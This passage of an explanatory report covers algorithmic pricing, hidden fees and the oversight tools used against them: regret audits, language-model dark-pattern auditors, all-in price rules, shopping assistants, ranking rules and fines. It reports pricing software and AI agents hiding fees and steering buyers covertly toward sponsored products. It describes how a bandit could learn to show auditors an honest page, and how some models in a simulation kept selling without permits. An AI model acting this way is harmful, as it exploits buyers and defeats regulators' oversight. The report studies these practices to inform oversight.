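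When Zhu and Chang gave everyone the same format, the changes were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and the gain for the large model was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Choosing the largest gains from a single run had also exaggerated the benefit. When they reran the four buyers who had gained most with the large model, the average gain fell from 229 units to 38, with a 95 percent interval from −34 to 109.

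The sellers may not have been very good at seeking profit. In a small test, a stronger profit instruction made them ask more prying questions but reduced their average profit from 57.5 to 33.8. If a seller isn't exploiting buyers, a rule against exploitation has little to prevent, and testing the rule on that seller can't show how it would work on a more capable one.

Zhu and Chang also replaced the language models with programmed sellers. One maximised profit and already offered each buyer the most valuable package, but at a price that left the buyer no gain. The rules gave buyers 44 units but cost this seller 68.5, so total welfare fell. Another seller forced buyers to take extras that they valued at less than the cost of providing them. The rules again gave buyers 44 units, but total welfare rose by 18.7. A company that measured only total welfare would have rejected the rules in the first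 case, although they helped buyers just as much as in the second.

Zhu and Chang conclude that their experiment can't establish whether guardrails work. *How language model agents reshape price competition* recommends testing a pricing system with different rivals, markets and interfaces instead of checking its prompt for bad intent. To test controls on hidden fees, a company would first have to confirm that its agent hides fees when it is free to do so. It could then add one control at a time, keeping the page format and the rest of the prompt the same, and repeat each run. Recording how much buyers lose, as well as how often a fee appears late, would show whether the agent had switched to another tactic, such as an odd pack size.

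## Which forms of outside oversight work?

A company that earns more by hiding fees has little reason to test its own software for the practice, but outsiders can provide some oversight. Regulators can audit prices and web pages, lawmakers can require all-in prices, buyers can use shopping tools, and marketplaces can decide which sellers to show first. Each measure works against some kinds of obfuscation but not others, and software that keeps learning will tend to shift toward the kinds that remain profitable.

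### Regret tests for pricing data

A regulator can look for collusion in a seller's sales records without seeing its code. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose measuring the seller's calibrated regret, which is the extra profit it could have made by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one:

regret = highest average profit with replacement prices − actual average profit

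A replacement rule might be to charge $9 whenever the seller charged $10. The calculation keeps the rivals' actual prices in every period.

The test exposes a cartel because it assumes that a rival would not have changed its price in response. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, two sellers charging 1.78 earned about 0.323 each per period. If one had charged about 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.78, it would have earned 0.355. A colluding seller gives up this gain because a price war would follow, but the test ignores the price war and counts the missed 0.032, or 10 percent of profit, as regret. When both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither could have earned more at another price, so the regret is zero.

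A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues construct a market where two sellers pass this weaker test while often charging more than the competitive price, so they require the stronger test.

The auditor also has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. If the software sometimes tries a price at random, the records contain some evidence. For prices it never tries, the audit assumes the outcome that makes the seller look worst. A competitive seller that never experiments can therefore fail the audit, and Hartline and colleagues think it is the seller's job to produce enough evidence. They also accept that sellers with badly designed software will fail, since better algorithms are easy to obtain. Such failures may be harder to accept when the software is a language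 model, because many of the models in Tran and Yu's tests followed crude pricing rules without colluding.

Sellers can cheat the audit by overstating their costs. In Calvano's market, the product cost 1 to make. If a seller convinced the auditor that the product cost about 1.35, a price of 1.78 would look like the best response to a rival charging the same, and the regret would vanish. Hartline and colleagues found this weakness in simulations, where Q-learners failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely but passed when the auditor allowed a wide range of possible costs. So a regulator would have to investigate what costs are reasonable. The method also needs a lot of data, which makes it better suited to online markets with frequent sales than to small shops.

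A seller that hides a fee because doing so is profitable would pass the audit, which catches sellers that forgo profit they could have made immediately. In the two-page example, switching to the all-in page would have cost this seller 14 cents per visitor. Hartline and colleagues designed their test for prices, not page designs. If it were extended to cover the display of fees, the honest seller would show a regret of 14 cents per visitor and might fail. To catch hidden fees, an auditor would have to measure the buyers' regret instead, meaning how much more they would have gained from the best offer available.

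Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, point out that audits detect collusion but don't prevent it. They instead subtract a penalty from the pricing software's reward when the software's prices depend on whether a rival has just undercut it. This substantially reduced collusion between Q-learners in their simulations. The penalty wouldn't apply to a seller that hides its fee whatever its rival does. It could even encourage hidden fees if two patient sellers show all-in prices only because each would respond to the other's hidden fee by hiding its own. Without that threat, both would earn more in the short run by hiding their fees.

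### Language models that inspect live sites

An auditor has to go through a purchase step by step to find a fee that appears late. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested whether a language model can do this kind of work, using data brokers' websites rather than shops. Data brokers trade in personal information, and California's privacy law lets people request their data from these companies. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, followed the request procedure on 456 brokers' sites, stopped before submitting anything, and reported which of eight dark patterns it had found.

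The researchers first examined 100 of the sites themselves. Even people found the judgements difficult. On the first 20 sites, agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.52 out of 1. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.74 on another 20.

When the prompt contained only definitions and instructions, the agent was right in 70.8 percent of its judgements. Telling it to act as an auditor lowered this to 63.6 percent, because the agent raised more false alarms. Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to that prompt raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. Sun and colleagues based some of the examples on the same 100 sites, so the agent might do less well on unfamiliar ones.

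With the best prompt, 88.0 percent of the dark patterns the model reported were real, and it found 74.4 percent of those the researchers had identified. Its performance varied a lot between patterns.

| Dark pattern | Share of reports that were correct | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting visual elements | 84.0% | 100% |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Barriers, such as demands for ID | 91.3% | 85.7% |
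| Conflicting information | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Instructions scattered over several pages | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The agent was best at spotting things visible on a single screen. It most often missed hidden information, the category closest to a late fee.

These error rates also leave out the sites where the agent didn't finish the procedure. It finished on 87 percent of the first 100 sites and 79 percent of the other 356. Technical breakdowns and security checks such as CAPTCHAs caused just over half of the failures. If hidden information is equally common on the sites where it didn't finish, an agent with these error rates would find only about a third of all cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that regulatory audits benefit from human oversight.

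Fees added late in checkout may be easier to detect than hidden privacy instructions, because the auditor can subtract the first price from the final total. Offers that are merely hard to compare would be more difficult to detect, because nothing on the page is hidden. If a shop sells an odd pack size, for example, the auditor would have to look at other shops to see the problem.

Auditors can also miss a hidden fee when software shows different pages to different visitors. If a contextual bandit hides the fee from half of all visitors, a single visit has a 50 percent chance of missing the practice, but five visits with randomly chosen visitor profiles would all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. A bandit rewarded only for sales gets no more reward for treating auditors differently, because they never buy anything. It could learn to show them the page with the full price if fines reduced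 its reward and something about their visits, such as the browser they used, identified them.

### What happened to prices when fees became visible

A rule that requires all-in prices prevents the software from leaving fees to a later page, so regulators don't need to work out how it chose to do so. Buyers could still pay as much as before if sellers added the fee to the headline price. In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues examined what hosts did after Airbnb made cleaning fees more transparent to visitors from the European Union. They compared how affected and less affected prices changed over time, which removes trends common to both.

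Cleaning fees fell by 2 to 4 percent, while hosts who charged no cleaning fee raised their nightly prices by 5 to 6 percent. Tran and colleagues explain that these hosts' listings now looked more affordable. For two nights, a flat at $150 a night with no fee cost $300, while one at $130 a night plus a $60 fee cost $320. The first flat had looked more expensive when guests saw only the nightly prices. Once they could see both totals, its host could charge more.

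The hosts who raised their nightly prices had no fee income to lose, so they weren't making up for lost fees. We can't infer from this result how much lost fee income the other hosts recovered. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, sellers did recover part of their lost fee income through the daily rate.

Guests may even have paid more on average. For a two-night stay, a 3 percent cut in a $60 cleaning fee saves $1.80, while a 5.5 percent rise on $150 a night at a listing without a fee adds $16.50. If hosts with cleaning fees didn't change their nightly prices, the average bill would rise as long as listings without fees made up more than about 10 percent of bookings. About 27 percent of London listings never charged a cleaning fee in 2018 and 2019, though they were booked less often than the others. A higher average bill wouldn't necessarily make guests worse off, because visible totals also help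 them find a place that suits them. According to UNLV, where one of the researchers works, the higher nightly rates led to fewer bookings in some cases.

California's all-in price law changed Airbnb's display in a similar way. Skift (2024) reported that American visitors normally saw the nightly rate first and could switch to a total, but that from July 2024 those in California would see the total before taxes immediately. This allowed a useful comparison between California and other states until the federal fee rule took effect ten months later. However, hosts can't easily set a different cleaning fee for guests from California, so changes in fees could spread to other states and make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

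All-in price rules cover drip pricing, but pricing software could respond by moving revenue into charges the rule excludes. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI buyers, notes that a page can omit tax from the first price and still comply with the federal rule by saying that it will add tax at checkout, which can leave a buyer unable to tell whether the total fits a budget.

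### A tool that finds the cheaper offer

A shopping tool can protect buyers from fees added late in a purchase without any change in the law. Researchers tested one in a marketplace experiment where 1,608 people bought real gift cards with a $15 allowance. Sellers used 33 different combinations of initial and final price. Some participants, chosen at random, had an automated assistant that told them when an identical card was available for less and linked to it.

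Drip pricing raised the average price that people paid for the same gift cards, compared with transparent pricing. The increase levelled off at about 10 percent, with a maximum of 13 percent. This is clearer evidence of harm than StubHub's 21 percent rise in spending, because part of that rise paid for better seats, whereas a gift card is worth the same whoever sells it.

The assistant reduced the incidence of overpayment by 63 percent. It also lowered the amounts overpaid enough to make transparent pricing the seller's most profitable strategy. A bandit algorithm selling to buyers who use this tool should therefore learn to show all-in prices, even if its reward stayed the same.

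In a real market, only some buyers would have such a tool. Suppose a share t of visitors have it and buy from the late-fee page 4.0 percent of the time, while everyone else buys 5.7 percent of the time. The page then sells to 5.7 − 1.7t percent of visitors. If the all-in page sells to 5.0 percent of both groups, it becomes more profitable once t exceeds about 41 percent, and an ordinary bandit will then show it to everyone. A tool could therefore protect people who don't use it, though the figures here are invented.

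That protection disappears if the software can recognise the tool's users. A contextual bandit would show them the all-in page and keep hiding the fee from everyone else. Huang and Xiao's sellers could not do this.

Sellers can also make the tool less useful by selling products that have no exact match. The assistant looked for identical gift cards, but it would have no identical product to compare with an unusual pack size or a mattress with its own model number. It would need to judge which products are close substitutes, which is harder.

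An AI agent that does the buying itself could go further. People who choose something for its low base price tend to stick with it even after they see the full price, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that a buyer can instruct an agent to stop if it can't determine the most the purchase could cost. A seller would earn nothing from such an agent by hiding fees, because it would never complete a purchase while the fees were unclear.

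AI buyers also have weaknesses, however. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had several models shop in a mock marketplace and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and reviews. All the models favoured products in the top row. Sellers facing such buyers could learn to compete for position instead of hiding fees. The company behind a shopping assistant may also have its own interests. In another experiment, people chose books from a real eBook catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored, and conversational AI steered their choices without their noticing.

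The gift-card experiment also suggests why a marketplace might police its sellers. Participants who encountered drip pricing trusted the platform less, even though an independent seller had set the fees. The assistant reduced their trust somewhat further, perhaps because it drew attention to the overcharging.

### Rankings that reward low prices

A marketplace can use its search results to influence what sellers learn. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested two ranking rules on Q-learning sellers in a market much like Calvano's. Under the simpler rule, buyers see only a fixed number of the cheapest products. Sellers have to cut prices to appear, but buyers lose some variety.

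In theory, this trade-off depends on whether the sellers compete. If they do, the rule pushes prices down to cost, and buyers gain as long as they can see more than about 37 percent of the products. If the sellers can sustain a full cartel, prices fall too little to make up for the lost variety. The rule makes a cartel harder to sustain, but patient sellers can still sustain one. With two sellers and only one on display, a cartel can survive if the discount factor is above 0.5, and Calvano and colleagues used 0.95.

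The Q-learners fell between these two cases. The simple rule lowered their prices, but not always by enough to benefit buyers, especially when the learners weighted future profit heavily. When buyers gained, consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 35 percent.

The other rule also rewards a seller for price cuts it made earlier. A seller that lowers its price keeps its extra exposure in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Rivals struggle to punish the price cut, because matching it doesn't win their customers back. Prices fell much further under this rule, even with patient sellers, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75 percent. Johnson and colleagues found that such rules can also raise the platform's profit, depending on how it makes money.

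Each seller in these experiments had only one price, so the experiments didn't test hidden fees. With fees, the result would depend on which price the platform ranks. Suppose two sellers both charge $100 in total, but one advertises $100 and the other advertises $80 and adds $20 at checkout. If the platform shows only the lowest advertised price, the seller advertising $100 disappears from the results. A rule designed to break up cartels would then train pricing software to hide fees. Ranking by total price removes the advantage of hiding them.

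Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb would prioritize total price over nightly rate in its search results, and rank the best-quality homes with the best total prices higher. A learning seller could respond by moving revenue into optional extras, which don't count towards the total. In a shop that ranked products by total price, it could offer a smaller pack, because 20 tablets at $4 would rank above 100 tablets at $10. Ranking by price per tablet would prevent this, but the platform would have to know which measure matters for each product.

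A platform may also prefer not to protect buyers. StubHub chose to show fees only at checkout across its whole site because this raised revenue. In Affonso's simulation, buyers did worst when the platform and the sellers were both learning to maximise their own rewards. Ranking rules protect buyers only if the platform earns enough from buyers' trust to adopt them, or if a regulator requires them.

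### Fines that software may not learn from

Fines can in principle reach any practice that the law prohibits, but they deter a seller's software only if the software connects the fine with what it did. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, put language models in charge of simulated shops that sold goods to businesses in several countries. Each model started with $80,000 and traded for 30 simulated days. Some sales required a permit, and the simulator fined the shop for each sale without one. The fine for the kth offence was

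fine = max($500, 15% of the order) × min(k, 5)

On small orders, the fines therefore rose from $500 to $2,500 and stayed there.

Across ten runs each, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged about $39,650 in fines and MiniMax M2.5 about $51,750, more than half of its starting money. These differences can't show whether fines deter, because Pan and colleagues didn't run the same models without fines, and Claude Fable 5 might have applied for its permits anyway.

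MiniMax's fines suggest that a large penalty isn't always enough. Its average of 22.7 offences would cost exactly $51,750 if every fine were at the minimum rate, so most of its orders were probably worth less than about $3,300. Its average profit margin was 12 percent, so it typically earned less than $400 on a sale that cost it $2,500 in fines. A seller that understood the rule and wanted a profit would have stopped, so the model's failure to get permits looks more like poor planning than a decision that breaking the rules was worth the fines.

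Hidden fees create a different problem, because breaking the rules can be profitable even with the risk of a fine. In the two-page example, a site with 1,000 visitors a day earns an extra $140 a day by showing the fee late, or about $51,000 a year. The maximum fine in Britain is £300,000 (about $400,000) or 10 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The site's annual turnover is about $2.1 million, so the most it could be fined is £300,000. If a case cost the company only the fine, hiding the fee would remain profitable unless the chance of receiving the maximum fine was at least 13 percent each year. That would be hard to achieve with an auditor that missed most hidden information.

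Even a sufficiently large fine would barely affect a bandit algorithm. The simulated shops paid the fine immediately after each unlawful sale, but the CMA's case against viagogo took a year to reach even a provisional finding. By then, the attribution window for the original visits would have closed, and a fine on the whole company wouldn't lower the score of the page that reveals fees late. The people who run the software would have to respond to the fine by removing that page or subtracting a penalty from the reward for each hidden fee.
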